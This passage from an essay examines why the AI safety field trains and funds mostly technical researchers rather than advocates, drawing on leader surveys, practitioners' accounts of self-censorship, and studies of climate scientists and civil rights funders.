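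Berg and colleagues suspect that alignment researchers favour testing models and studying their internal workings because progress there is more tangible, measurable and prestigious. This applies the incentive explanation to choices between kinds of research, and it comes from a company with a declared interest in neglected approaches. By contrast, some respondents complained in written comments, which the company summarised with a language model, that the field might reward good communication more than real progress. They were probably thinking of colleagues who write popular forum posts, but the complaint shows that people outside advocacy also think the field's rewards favour other people.

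### What leaders say the field lacks

In 2024 the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at a meeting of leaders from effective altruism's main community organisations. Its *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how valuable it would be to recruit for various skills over the next five years. Leadership and strategy averaged 6.8, the highest score. Management, government and policy expertise, and media skills also scored highly, while many technical skills scored lower and philosophical training came last at 3.0. Among personal traits, the leaders valued good judgement, altruism and honesty more than analytical intelligence, which fits AE Studio's finding that people in these communities value intelligence less than their colleagues think.

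These scores are evidence that leaders wanted people with skills for action, but they concern the whole of effective altruism. On average the leaders would have given AI about 27 per cent of the movement's resources, and a leader might have wanted better managers mainly for malaria charities. The organisers had also invited people partly for their expertise in the movement's public image and in funding, and such people might tend to value media skills. Attendees had half an hour for the survey, and several told Rethink Priorities that their answers might change if they thought for longer.

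The leaders who wanted more managers and policy experts also rated young machine learning researchers about as highly as any other recruits. They estimated how much good a recruit from various groups would do over a career, compared with a typical attendee at the movement's main conferences. The highest estimate was 3 times as much, and the groups that received it included doctoral students at the top three machine learning programmes and professors at leading universities. The leaders may have hoped that the young researchers would go on to become leaders themselves.

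*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 experts in AI safety, chosen for seniority and variety and interviewed between March 2023 and February 2024. Asked how the field might prevent a disaster, they spoke most about technical solutions, spreading a concern for safety among AI researchers, sensible regulation and building a basic science of AI. Asked about the field's mistakes, several named its past neglect of policy and its reliance on overly theoretical arguments. Others named its advocacy of a pause in AI development, which they thought unhelpful. Some therefore regretted too little action and others the wrong kind of action, and there was no general agreement that the field should turn from research to lobbying.

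By February 2026 leaders seemed more ready to make that shift. Before the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers on catastrophic risk, the organisers asked attendees to choose up to three of 14 areas of work that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15 per cent of the 58 people who answered. The head of CeSIA cites this result in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* and argues that the field has yet to act on it.

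Leaders may still have considered technical research important. The question was about where more resources should go, and someone could think technical research matters most but already has enough. If everyone had chosen three areas at random, about 21 per cent of people would have chosen each one, so 15 per cent is low but hardly a rejection. "Policy and governance" also includes policy research, such as think-tank papers, so some votes for it were votes for research.

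The attendees were also not a representative sample of the field. One critic guessed that the organisers invited people from a circle that accounts for perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about AI safety. Others noted that several schools of thought had few representatives, or lacked their sharpest critics of the mainstream view. It is unclear which way this biased the vote. More academic machine learning researchers might have raised the score for technical work, but more members of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, would surely have raised the one for advocacy.

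### Why training has not followed

Leaders asked for policy, management and media skills in 2024, yet in 2026 the field's programmes had seven or eight research places for every non-research place. One Summit attendee commented that "most existing AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for the labs", adding that this was fine but not enough. The broad view in memos written for the Summit was that the field was short of talent rather than money, so what the programmes teach matters a lot.

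Many of the people with most influence over strategy say they want something other than the current emphasis on research. We would expect them to defend that emphasis if it were still a deliberate strategy, so inertia and incentives explain the mismatch better. An established research fellowship has mentors, a reputation and thousands of applicants, and it can show donors how many of its graduates work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A new school for lobbyists would have none of these. No one has the job of making sure that the programmes, taken together, match what leaders think the field needs. Few of the leaders who agreed with the Non-Trivial graduate were working on the problem, and they often did not know about one another's efforts.

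This is evidence only against the view that the present mix is a deliberate strategy. Leaders may have had good reasons for preferring research in 2018 and changed their minds since, as the interviews of 2023 and 2024 and the vote of 2026 suggest. Programmes would then be lagging behind the leaders' views. Two years is not long to design a course, find staff and raise money for it. But half of the Summit respondents thought there was at least an even chance that AI would be able to do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in today's economy by 2033, so by their own estimates a two-year delay is serious.

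Leaders could also want skills that no fellowship can supply. The experienced employer who preferred to promote researchers to management noted that considerable effort already goes into training people for government and policy. He thought there was no similar route for leadership and strategy because nobody in any field knows how to teach them well. If so, the best way to find leaders is to hire people who have already led something, and the shortage of courses is not evidence of bias. This is a good explanation for the skill the leaders ranked first, but it is less convincing for media work, since newspapers, political parties and campaign groups routinely train beginners.

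Beginners can also do more damage in some jobs than in others. One reader of the Non-Trivial graduate's survey suggested that a trainee's weak paper wastes a mentor's time, while a trainee who runs an organisation's operations badly can hurt the organisation. The graduate replied that employers had told him the same thing. A trainee lobbyist could do similar harm in a clumsy first meeting with a senator's staff. This risk is a reason to supervise trainees closely or place them with experienced lobbyists, and it helps to explain why non-research programmes are small, but not why there are so few of them.

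Leaders may also choose advocacy in surveys because doing so commits them to nothing. People who choose it as the area that most needs money may still spend their own budgets on research, and neither survey covered what the respondents' organisations were doing. Comparing each leader's answers with their organisation's hiring over the next two years would show which of them followed through. There are some signs of change. ML4Good has added a governance bootcamp for people who do not plan to become researchers, and MATS has its new track for entrepreneurial generalists, though both are small compared with the research fellowships.

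## First-hand accounts of reputation, status and self-censorship

AE Studio did not ask alignment researchers why they had chosen research, but some people in the field have explained, in essays and long online arguments, why they and their colleagues avoid campaigning. They describe motives that can't be learned from staff lists. Most of them are arguing for one side, though, and they write more about other people's motives than their own.

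### The idea people avoided

For years, many people who feared that AI could kill everyone gave little thought to slowing it down. Katja Grace is a researcher at AI Impacts, which surveys AI experts and studies how the technology might develop. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) wrote that people around her responded to huge technical difficulties with enthusiasm but treated political difficulties as a reason to drop the subject. Her idea of slowing AI includes many ordinary actions, such as writing newspaper articles or asking companies to agree on when they would pause.

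People gave her respectable reasons for not trying. They said that China or a less careful company would take the lead, that regulators would not understand the technology, or that any delay would be too short to matter. She listed other motives separately, as less creditable. Some people disliked obstructing a project that others cared about, and some did not want to look like Luddites. Others found building a mind too interesting to want it stopped, or hoped that advanced AI would arrive in time to extend their own lives. She also thought there had been something close to a taboo on the topic.

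Grace's list fits the selection explanation better than the incentive explanation. A taste for deep problems and a dislike of conflict are matters of temperament, and none of the motives she lists is about protecting a job or a grant. But people may find it easier to admit that AI fascinates them than to admit, or even notice, that they are looking after their careers. Grace warns that she has only "a one-person window" into a large community. Some of the motives she lists came up in conversation, while others only seemed to her to be at work.

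The double standard she describes is better evidence than guesses about motives, because others could check it by comparing how the field discussed the two kinds of problem. She says people would have given up on technical safety in 2005 if they had judged it as harshly as politics. A defender could answer that programmers and mathematicians had good reason to expect more of themselves in technical work. That would justify leaving the campaigning to others, but not refusing to think about it.

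Holly Elmore, who organises protests for a pause in AI development, made a similar complaint in 2023. She argued that the field had hardly tried public advocacy, so even a bland campaign could widen the range of ideas people take seriously. In her view, people in the field had come to see AI companies as doing a legitimate job and themselves as asking for a favour. One sympathetic reader told her that organising a protest must be uncomfortable or even scary. He suspected that some people had preferred interesting alignment research to low-status work on regulation, but said there had also been good reasons to wait, such as a complete lack of public support.

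### Leaving out the main risk

People who do work in policy often soften what they say. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the head of CeSIA writes that almost every think tank whose members speak freely to him about extinction, including his own, obscures the subject in public. When CeSIA redesigned its website, someone persuaded the staff to remove the page about risks, which he now considers an error.

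A reader urged him to put the risks back, pointing out that even Anthropic's website mentions loss of control. He replied that 99 per cent of CeSIA's impact comes from its other work, that the website mostly serves to open doors, and that the change was not a priority. He still accepts much of the reasoning he criticises in others when it comes to his own front page.

His best example is a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten civil-society groups. Most of them had already signed a public call for "red lines", meaning limits that no AI developer may cross. The submission referred repeatedly to unacceptable risks but named none, not even cyberattacks. The groups hoped it would gain them access, and feared that an official who disagreed about one named risk would dismiss the whole submission. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, pressed the others to name the risks, then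 declined to sign and sent its own submission. This is good evidence of self-censorship because he knew what the groups believed in private and could see what they had left out.

His count of submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance is weaker evidence. He searched 1,534 of them for exact words and found "cyber" in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A reader used an AI model to search by meaning instead and found 108 that raised loss of control or something like it. The head of CeSIA looked again and counted about nine that spoke of extinction, permanent loss of human power or uncontrollable superintelligence. He blames self-censorship for the low number, but it may be low because most of these organisations don't believe in such risks.

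Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the silence is a mistake. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he recalls a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to say what they really thought. The boldest of them suggested that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, and that this could start in as little as three years.

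He also cites the reception of a blunt book on extinction that he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early thinker on the subject. Of seven national security professionals they approached for an endorsement, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares admits that few of the celebrities he wrote to out of the blue replied, and that most elected officials declined to comment, although some praised the book in private. These officials were censoring themselves too, which suggests that they still saw a risk in speaking openly.

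Other people's experience suggests otherwise. An American reader of the CeSIA head's post could not name anyone who had won over a political operator by arguing from superintelligence to extinction, but had succeeded by describing a terrorist group that uses AI to make a virus. However, a PauseAI organiser who once favoured recruiting people through worries other than extinction wrote in a comment on Soares's essay that this had not worked. The organisers got their material into a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI and received no response. The organiser now wants every campaign to put extinction first.

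These are single cases, and each could be luck. A professional advocate who commented on the CeSIA head's post described a larger test by the research group Social Change Lab. It compared how descriptions of eleven harms affected about 3,500 people's willingness to act. Extinction resonated least. Reading about AI-enabled warfare made people more concerned about extinction than reading about extinction did. If officials react the same way, a lobbyist who talks about weapons may be choosing an effective argument, although she is still leaving out what worries her most.

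### Staying friendly on purpose

Earlier in 2022, Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, to imagine oil executives and environmentalists as one happy community who go to the same parties. He thought AI safety worked like this and gave reasons to keep it that way. AI companies paid for good safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. Most AI researchers outside the field were neutral or friendly towards safety, but might start to see its supporters as enemies if the field tried to stop AI research. The companies might also agree to stopgap measures, such as a shared policy on publishing dangerous results.

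He also feared helping the wrong companies. He thought a campaign to shame AI developers would do most harm to the companies that can be shamed, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He asked whether it would be better for OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook in 2044, using dates he had made up. He called the case for turning against the friendlier companies "pretty slim".

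Alexander's reasons concern the field's reputation and don't depend on anyone fearing for their own career. He considers its good name among AI researchers useful and thinks a hostile campaign would use it up. His argument is also compatible with a lot of action, and he discusses alliances with labour unions and privacy advocates, as well as regulation that AI companies would accept. It explains why people avoid confronting those companies better than it explains why so few people lobby.

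Grace answers that many AI researchers also fear a catastrophe, so asking for caution is a way of cooperating with them. If people are worried that companies would retaliate, she says, they should say so instead of calling it a betrayal to ask for slower progress. She adds that if campaigning for slower progress would damage friendships in the field, people outside the field could do it.

She also questions whether fear of a rival is a good reason to hurry. In one of her simple games, each of two players chooses whether to build a powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that both players lose 10. If the world survives and only one player has built, the builder takes 10 from the other. Your average result is:

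| | Your rival builds | Your rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

You do better by building if your rival builds, and by holding back if your rival holds back. With a different chance of disaster, p, building alone is worth

−1 − 10p + 10(1 − p) = 9 − 20p

This is positive only if p is below 45 per cent. If your rival is certain to build, joining in is better whenever p is below 90 per cent. Between those two figures, the right choice depends on what you expect your rival to do. Grace points out that the numbers are made up, but they show that Alexander's argument needs the less careful companies to carry on whatever anyone says. It is much weaker if a campaign could slow them down too.

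### What campaigning does to a community

While working at OpenAI, Richard Ngo worried that a field organised around campaigning for a pause would become pessimistic and tribal, like environmentalists who oppose nuclear power because it might distract people from the "real problem". He had already seen people in the field dismiss useful research on similar grounds. He said he would also like AI development to go more slowly and was not asking anyone to stop advocating a pause. He wanted advocates to protect a culture in which people try to understand the problem clearly.

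Ngo has also argued that the field already seeks too much power. If he is right, hiring more lobbyists could give outsiders more reason to distrust it, much as Ahmed and Metcalf distrust its influence in Congress. But outsiders can more easily judge a group that campaigns in public than one that gains influence by placing its people in legislators' offices, so his argument is a stronger objection to quiet influence than to open advocacy. Another of Ngo's objections is that raising the alarm without concrete proposals can backfire. The head of CeSIA replies that advocates now have plenty of proposals.

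In 2022 a forum post urged more people to leave technical research and work on buying time before dangerous AI arrives. In a long reply, one commenter predicted that a community devoted mainly to political advocacy "would very quickly go insane". The commenter thought campaigners would be tempted to exaggerate or lie, honest people would leave, and the rest would lose track of what the problem was. The commenter also said newcomers should not spend their first few years persuading others, because it is hard to think honestly about an idea while selling it.

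Another reader asked why the field shouldn't give up a little integrity when the world was at stake. The answer was that people with a lot of money and many talented young followers attract others who want to use them, and they need clear judgement to resist this. Each small compromise would also make the next one easier to accept.

These are predictions, and the reply gave little evidence about safety groups that had actually lobbied. The writer also conceded that clever people had talked themselves into working on more powerful AI, so technical work does not protect anyone's judgement. But the writer considered buying time one of the best uses of their own career, and mainly feared thousands of inexperienced people trying it at once. That would be a good reason to train beginners in research and leave advocacy to experienced people, which gives the deliberate-strategy explanation some support,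 at least for the training programmes.

### Fear or judgement

Someone may keep quiet because she would lose a job or an invitation by speaking, or because she thinks that speaking would do harm. Soares suspects that many people mistake the first reason for the second. He says they would feel uncomfortable contradicting everyone else in the room, and conclude that the others would react badly.

Officials do sometimes react badly to campaigning and to talk of very powerful AI. Some institutions invite CeSIA because they see it as a serious organisation, and its head says that international bodies will let purely campaigning groups go only so far. He also cites Dean Ball, who favours light regulation and so has little reason to make excuses for quiet advocates. After an AI summit in Delhi, Ball reported that global policy circles consider talk of very powerful AI impolite and slightly discrediting,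 partly because people hear it as an American imperialist idea. Ball still changed some minds there, with a report in hand.

One way to tell fear from judgement is to ask whether people who keep quiet want others to speak. People who fear for their own position should be glad when someone else names the risk, while those who think naming it harms the cause should want everyone to keep quiet. AI Safety Connect, which runs events alongside the international AI summits, has invited Roman Yampolskiy, a researcher who puts the chance of doom at 99.999 per cent. By inviting outspoken speakers, organisers can protect their own standing while still letting officials hear the argument. The groups behind the joint submission seem to have acted on judgement, since they had already signed a public call for red lines and the ten of them would have shared any blame for a blunt submission.

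The head of CeSIA would like civil servants and people inside AI companies to sign joint statements anonymously. He proposes this for a different purpose, but it could be another way to test why people stay silent. If many people who had refused to sign under their own names signed anonymously, fear would be the likelier reason for their silence.

Some caution comes from honest doubt. A commenter on Soares's essay said he avoids telling officials that the race to build advanced AI is ridiculous and should stop, because a movement to stop it could make things worse. He gave the example of Iranian leftists who confidently opposed the Shah and then got a revolution they did not want. Another commenter replied that people with such doubts tend to tell outsiders that stopping is naive, and leave out that they would stop if they could. The first commenter admitted that he had sometimes made this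 mistake, which can mislead officials about what people in the field want.

People also judge the same events differently. Soares had advised the drafters of SB 1047, Senator Wiener's vetoed 2024 bill, to say much more plainly that AI could cause extinction. A friend who helped write the bill thought the veto proved it was already too controversial. Soares thought politicians had opposed it because it looked like ordinary regulation of a new industry, but he concedes that the veto fits both views. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thought a stronger bill would have been less likely to pass, and attributed Washington's greater openness mostly to AI becoming more capable, not to anyone's courage. Soares recalls saying at the time that his version might be less likely to pass but would do more for public debate, though he says this could easily be hindsight.

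### Credit for changing minds

The head of CeSIA sees a problem of status rather than fear, because advocates have nothing like a citation index. He thinks the people who evaluate think tanks often have research instincts and enjoy new arguments, so an advocate who repeats a familiar message to a tenth official has nothing new to show them. He would judge AI governance work by how many minds it changes, and he sorts policymakers into four levels, from those who know that serious people see a big problem to those who push for safety at some personal sacrifice.

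Such a scale could show whether officials as a group were becoming more concerned, but it could not easily show who deserved the credit. If officials need to hear the same message from several independent people, as he believes, the last person an official hears before being persuaded may have contributed no more than the first, and a funder would have no good way to divide the credit. Better records would therefore narrow the status gap between researchers and advocates but not close it.

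### Witnesses with something to gain

Many of these witnesses benefit if readers believe them. The head of CeSIA leads a group that does advocacy, Soares was asking people to pre-order his upcoming book, and Elmore wanted people to join her protests. On the other side, a commenter pointed out that Ngo had criticised a movement to pause AI while working for an AI company, and Ngo added a note about it within the hour. The commenter remembered becoming much more positive about advertising after joining Google and slowly becoming cynical again after leaving. People can therefore sincerely adopt views that suit their employer without noticing.

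Enjoyment can bias people in the same way. Another reader told Ngo that he seemed to prefer a future of research because it was fun and more or less his job. Ngo answered that people do better research when a problem excites them. That is true, but an advocate could say the same about campaigning. When someone on a forum urged people in AI safety to ask whether they avoided protests out of embarrassment, one reply noted that the bias runs in both directions. People who like action probably overrate protests and undervalue research.

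Statements that go against the speaker's interest therefore deserve more weight. Grace did research for a living and still argued that the field was neglecting action, although she said she was undecided on whether any particular near-term attempt to slow AI was a good idea. The person who attacked mass advocacy wanted to do some of that work personally. The head of CeSIA would gain from telling donors that bluntness has no downside, but he concedes that it can lose an organisation its place in official meetings.

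People's admissions about their own behaviour are also more reliable than their guesses about colleagues. When AE Studio asked people in the field about their colleagues' values, they misjudged them. The CeSIA head admits that he softened his organisation's public message. A moderator of the forum where Soares posted his essay admits to having sometimes been more cautious than they now wished, largely because other people kept advising caution. Nobody in these accounts says that they took a research job because it was safer or more prestigious. The accounts are therefore fairly good evidence that people in the field censor themselves, but much weaker evidence that career incentives pushed them into research. Few people would admit to this motive in public, and people who chose advocacy, could not find a job and left the field are unlikely to write essays about it.

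## Studies of scientists and foundations in other fields

Climate scientists have argued for decades about whether to campaign, and civil rights groups have long relied on outside donors. Social scientists have measured some of the effects in both cases, so we can check a few assumptions that people in AI safety mostly support with anecdotes.

### What advocacy costs an expert

AI safety groups that avoid campaigning often fear that it would make them less credible. John Kotcher saw the same fear among scientists during four years as a communications officer at the US National Academy of Sciences, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*. He and his colleagues at George Mason University tested it in an experiment, which they published in 2017 as *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*

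A member of the team describes the design in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. In the summer of 2014, more than 1,200 American adults read a biography of Dr Dave Wilson, a fictional climate scientist, and one of his Facebook posts. Each person saw one of six versions of the post, chosen at random, which ranged from plain information to a call for a particular policy.

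Readers found Wilson about equally credible in five of the six versions of the post, and less credible only when he said that the solution to climate change was to build more nuclear power plants. Their trust in climate scientists as a group did not depend on which version they had read.

IFLScience's *Scientists shouldn't be too scared of the public when discussing climate change* reports that the team suggested people are more likely to object when a scientist endorses a specific standpoint. But one of the posts that did no harm also endorsed a specific policy, a limit on carbon dioxide from power plants, so the choice of policy probably mattered more. The team also suggested that some readers wrongly believe nuclear power is a major cause of climate change. To those readers, a climate scientist who recommends it would seem to misunderstand the subject.

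The experiment could have missed a small cost. With about 200 people reading each version, the margin of error on the difference between two versions, in standard deviations, is roughly

1.96 × √(1/200 + 1/200) ≈ 0.2

The study would therefore probably have missed a drop of a tenth of a standard deviation in Wilson's credibility after one post, and a real advocate posts many times. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the publisher's announcement, quotes Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the study. He welcomed it but warned scientists not to take it as permission to say anything without thinking about the consequences.

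The same research group (Beall, Myers and colleagues) then studied flu, marijuana, climate change and severe weather in *Controversy matters*. They compared scientists who only gave information with others who proposed an uncontroversial or a controversial solution. Proposing a solution raised the scientist's credibility in some cases and lowered it in one. The effect depended a lot on whether readers thought the scientist wanted to serve the public.

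Taking a political side seems to hurt academics more than asking for a policy does. In another set of online experiments, economists showed 3,700 Americans and 135 journalists invented academic profiles with different political leanings. People found politically neutral academics the most credible. The more strongly a profile leaned either way, the less credible people found the academic's research and the less the public wanted to read it, especially people who leaned the other way.

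Surveys suggest that most people accept advocacy by scientists. In 2021, Viktoria Cologna and colleagues reported that majorities of German and American citizens, and of climate scientists, supported policy advocacy by climate researchers. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), which Cologna co-wrote, surveyed nearly 72,000 people. It found that 23 per cent thought scientists should not advocate for specific policies, while 52 per cent wanted scientists to be more involved in making policy. People might be less accepting when a scientist advocates something they dislike, as the nuclear post suggests.

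These results weaken the argument that an AI safety researcher who asks for a law will lose the public's trust. They also suggest that party politics is the larger danger for a field with so few conservatives. But AI safety groups worry mostly about their standing with officials, diplomats and AI researchers, not with the public. An official may stop inviting a group to meetings because its demands are awkward for her, even if she believes what it says.

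Most of the public also has a settled idea of what a climate scientist is, but people may see someone who tests AI models at Anthropic or OpenAI as either an independent expert or a company spokesman. Her call for regulation might look brave or self-serving depending on which they assume. Her employer might object too. Kotcher and his colleagues measured what readers thought of a scientist, so their results don't show how speaking out would affect her job.

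### Worried scientists who do not campaign

Dablander, Sachisthal and colleagues' *Climate change engagement of scientists* (2024) is the largest study of what keeps scientists from taking action. They emailed more than 250,000 academics and received 9,220 replies from 115 countries and all fields and career stages. Many respondents had changed how they live because of climate change, but fewer had taken part in advocacy or activism.

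Dablander and colleagues explain the difference with a two-step model. Scientists must overcome intellectual and practical barriers to become willing to campaign, and then further barriers to do it. *Why should scientists take the lead in the fight against climate change*, a news article on the survey, mentions fear of compromising one's objectivity, lack of training in communication and advocacy, and the belief that a scientist's duty ends with producing knowledge. UC San Diego's *Climate crisis survey reveals scientists' willingness to act and barriers to action* describes the barriers as psychological, social and institutional.

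A made-up example shows why the two steps matter. Suppose 60 of 100 scientists are willing to campaign and 20 of them do. Removing every barrier between willingness and action would raise the number of campaigners to 60. Persuading the other 40 to become willing, without removing those barriers, would raise it only to about 33, because two-thirds of willing scientists would still not campaign.

If the selection explanation is right, most people in AI safety stop at the first step because campaigning does not appeal to them. If the incentive explanation is right, many would like to campaign but never do. Most of the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed wanted slower AI development, but this does not show that they were willing to campaign for it. Also asking respondents whether they would campaign and whether they had would help to separate the explanations.

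Lack of training is a barrier separate from both career incentives and temperament. A scientist may be outgoing, secure in her job and convinced that advocacy works, and still not know how to talk to a legislator. This barrier may be especially important in AI safety, where most training places are for researchers.

Scientists' beliefs about their role are harder to classify as incentive or temperament. *Between Two Worlds*, by researchers who surveyed 329 natural and social scientists in 41 countries, reports that engagement depended significantly on how well people thought environmental activism fitted their identity as scientists, particularly values such as objectivity. People might hold such beliefs before training or acquire them during it. If training instils them, a fellowship that teaches people to think of themselves as researchers could make them less willing to campaign without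 changing their temperament.

Fewer than 4 per cent of the academics contacted for the climate survey replied, and the researchers acknowledge that people already involved in climate change may have been more likely to reply. The proportions are therefore probably too high for scientists in general, though the reasons people gave for holding back may still be typical of those who care. The researchers also cared about the result. In the University of Amsterdam's *Scientists and climate change* (2024), the co-author Adam Aron, a psychologist who studies collective action, hopes that the study will get people engaged.

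The survey also covered scientists in every field, including many who did not work on climate change. People who work on AI safety usually chose the field because the risk worried them, so climate researchers are a closer comparison. *Climate actions by climate and non-climate researchers* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Haslbeck, 2024), a second analysis of the same replies, found that climate researchers reported doing more than other researchers, both in their own lives and in public, so specialist knowledge evidently does not stop people from acting.

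However, most of these campaigners kept their research jobs and wrote letters or joined marches in their spare time. Head counts miss this kind of part-time advocacy. The complaint about AI safety is mainly that it has too few full-time advocates and organisations, and a survey of academics provides little evidence about why people do not leave research altogether.

### Erring on the side of least drama

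Experts can also hold back in what they write. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists tend to choose the less alarming of the conclusions open to them. They call this "erring on the side of least drama" and trace it to scientific values such as restraint, objectivity and scepticism, which lead researchers to demand more evidence for dramatic claims.

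They first compare forecasts with what happened. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, projected that sea levels would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but they rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Temperatures rose at a rate near the top of the projected range. IPCC projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

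The forecasters did not always err in the same direction. The IPCC's first report projected more warming than occurred, and the IPCC was slightly more forceful about hurricanes than a later group of ten experts. Brysse and colleagues rely on the few forecasts that someone had already checked, and accept that other causes may have contributed, such as the difficulty of modelling accelerating change.

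One case shows how scientists may become cautious about public warnings. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Conservative newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would put out no more press releases until it had a complete story. In 2011 a hole did open over the Arctic, comparable to those over the Antarctic in some years.

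The second case is the West Antarctic ice sheet, whose breakup could raise sea levels by 3 to 6 metres over several centuries or longer. By the time of the IPCC's 2007 report, parts of it were changing much faster than the models had predicted. The authors could have used the models with warnings, reported several rough estimates or presented their figure as a probable minimum. Instead they left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice and projected a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. Individual scientists soon published estimates as high as 2 metres.

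Several of the authors told the interviewers that this was the best judgement they could make with the evidence they had, and it may have been. But the ozone scientist Jonathan Shanklin said that, for many scenarios, scientists' best guesses were more pessimistic than the published figures. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC reports, thought that each had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. Brysse and colleagues suspect that this tendency is stronger in groups that have to agree on a text than in scientists working alone.

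This resembles the joint submission that CeSIA declined to sign because it named no risks. In both cases people agreed on a text milder than many of them would have written on their own. IPCC authors from many countries showed this caution, not only those who faced hostile American newspapers, which is good evidence that it can come from ordinary professional habits as well as fear for one's career.

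The pressure on AI safety researchers differs in direction from the pressure on climate scientists. Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for being too undramatic. In AI safety, people such as Nate Soares and the head of CeSIA publicly criticise colleagues for this fault, and some prominent researchers publish very high estimates of the risk. The field also cannot check past forecasts of catastrophe against what happened, as climate scientists can with sea levels, so it cannot yet establish whether its official statements err towards caution or alarm.

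The bias affects what experts say as well as what jobs they take. Oreskes and Lewandowsky (2015), in *Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy*, argue that reticence is more than a matter of style. In AI safety, this means a cautious group can weaken the case for a law even if it employs many lobbyists.

### Donors and the civil rights movement

Sociologists have long disagreed about whether wealthy donors tame protest movements. In a 1986 article, *Channeling Black Insurgency*, Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert compared newspaper records of civil rights protests with funding records. They asked whether professional organisations and outside money had started the movement, and whether the money had then changed its course. According to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, they found that protest came first and the money followed, with donors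 reacting to a movement that black communities had already built.

A donor who follows a movement still chooses which parts of it to enlarge, so the order of events doesn't settle the second question. Suppose ten groups each have $100,000 and a donor gives $500,000 to each of the two most moderate. Those two now control 60 per cent of the movement's money, up from 20, even though nobody has changed their mind or their tactics. Jenkins and Eckert thought patrons had channelled the civil rights movement into professional organisations in something like this way. The Ford Foundation, for instance, supported dozens of civil rights groups in the late 1960s but gave by far its largest grants to two of them, according to Greater Diversity News' *Funding a Social Movement*.

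The sociologist Herbert Haines found in 1984 that moderate civil rights groups received more money as radicals became more militant. If the same happened in AI safety, protesters such as PauseAI might help quieter groups raise money, whereas Scott Alexander feared that a hostile campaign would damage them. But civil rights donors were responding to a mass movement and riots, and protests against AI are tiny by comparison.

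The evidence that funders steered a movement is stronger in an earlier case. For its first two decades, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) worked mainly against lynching. It got an anti-lynching bill through the House of Representatives, though not the Senate, and in 1923 won a Supreme Court ruling against mob-dominated trials. From the 1930s it put most of its resources into fighting segregated schools. In *The Price of Civil Rights*, Francis (2019) argues that the NAACP's largest donor was a main cause of this change. She calls this "movement capture", in which private funders use their money to shape the agenda of groups that need it.

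The donor was the Garland Fund, which Charles Garland set up with an inheritance he did not want. He told its directors not to control the groups they supported, and at first they only considered applications. Their first grants to the NAACP, about $3,400 in all, paid for publicity for the anti-lynching bill. In May 1929 they stopped accepting applications and decided to design projects themselves.

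James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader and the fund's only black director, recommended in 1924 that it put work against lynching first. In October 1929 a committee's plan set aside $10,000 for that work, the smallest item in a budget of about $300,000. In 1930 the directors voted six to five for a plan that offered $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, railway carriages, juries and housing, and nothing for racial violence. Then the Depression cut the fund's assets. The directors eventually approved only $10,000, and the NAACP's lawyer concentrated on schools.

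Francis read the archives of both organisations and sorted the subjects of 29 years of NAACP board minutes. Racial violence took up most of the board's attention in every year until 1931, and education did after that. The letters show that the NAACP did not make this change entirely willingly. Walter White, who was drafting the plan for the NAACP, delayed sending it to the fund's treasurer and then told him, "I will give you what you want."

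Other scholars think the NAACP, which was poor, made a sensible bargain with a donor whose interests overlapped with its own. Francis agrees that this is part of the explanation, but says it ignores the power of white donors over a black organisation and treats the donors' account as a record of what the NAACP wanted. The letters are good evidence that White resented the fund's control, but weaker evidence of what would have happened without the fund. No foundation or large donor had supported the NAACP before, so the alternative was probably a small anti-lynching campaign rather than a well-funded one, and the schools campaign led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools.

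Francis says that capture is most likely when an organisation is young, funders are scarce or its finances are unstable. Much of AI safety meets all three conditions. But the Garland Fund moved the NAACP from lobbying and publicity to lawsuits, which are also a form of action, rather than to research. Her case is therefore stronger evidence that a dominant funder can set a movement's priorities than that funders prefer research.

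Capture also requires a group that wanted something else before the money came. When Open Philanthropy entered AI safety in 2015, there was no movement of advocates for it to redirect, and it helped to create many of the groups it supported. The Center for AI Policy did have its own agenda, which it kept until it closed. This is closer to what Jenkins and Eckert describe, where donors exert influence by choosing which groups to fund. To find capture in AI safety, a historian would need groups' early plans and their private letters to grantmakers, as Francis had for the NAACP.

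### Climate foundations

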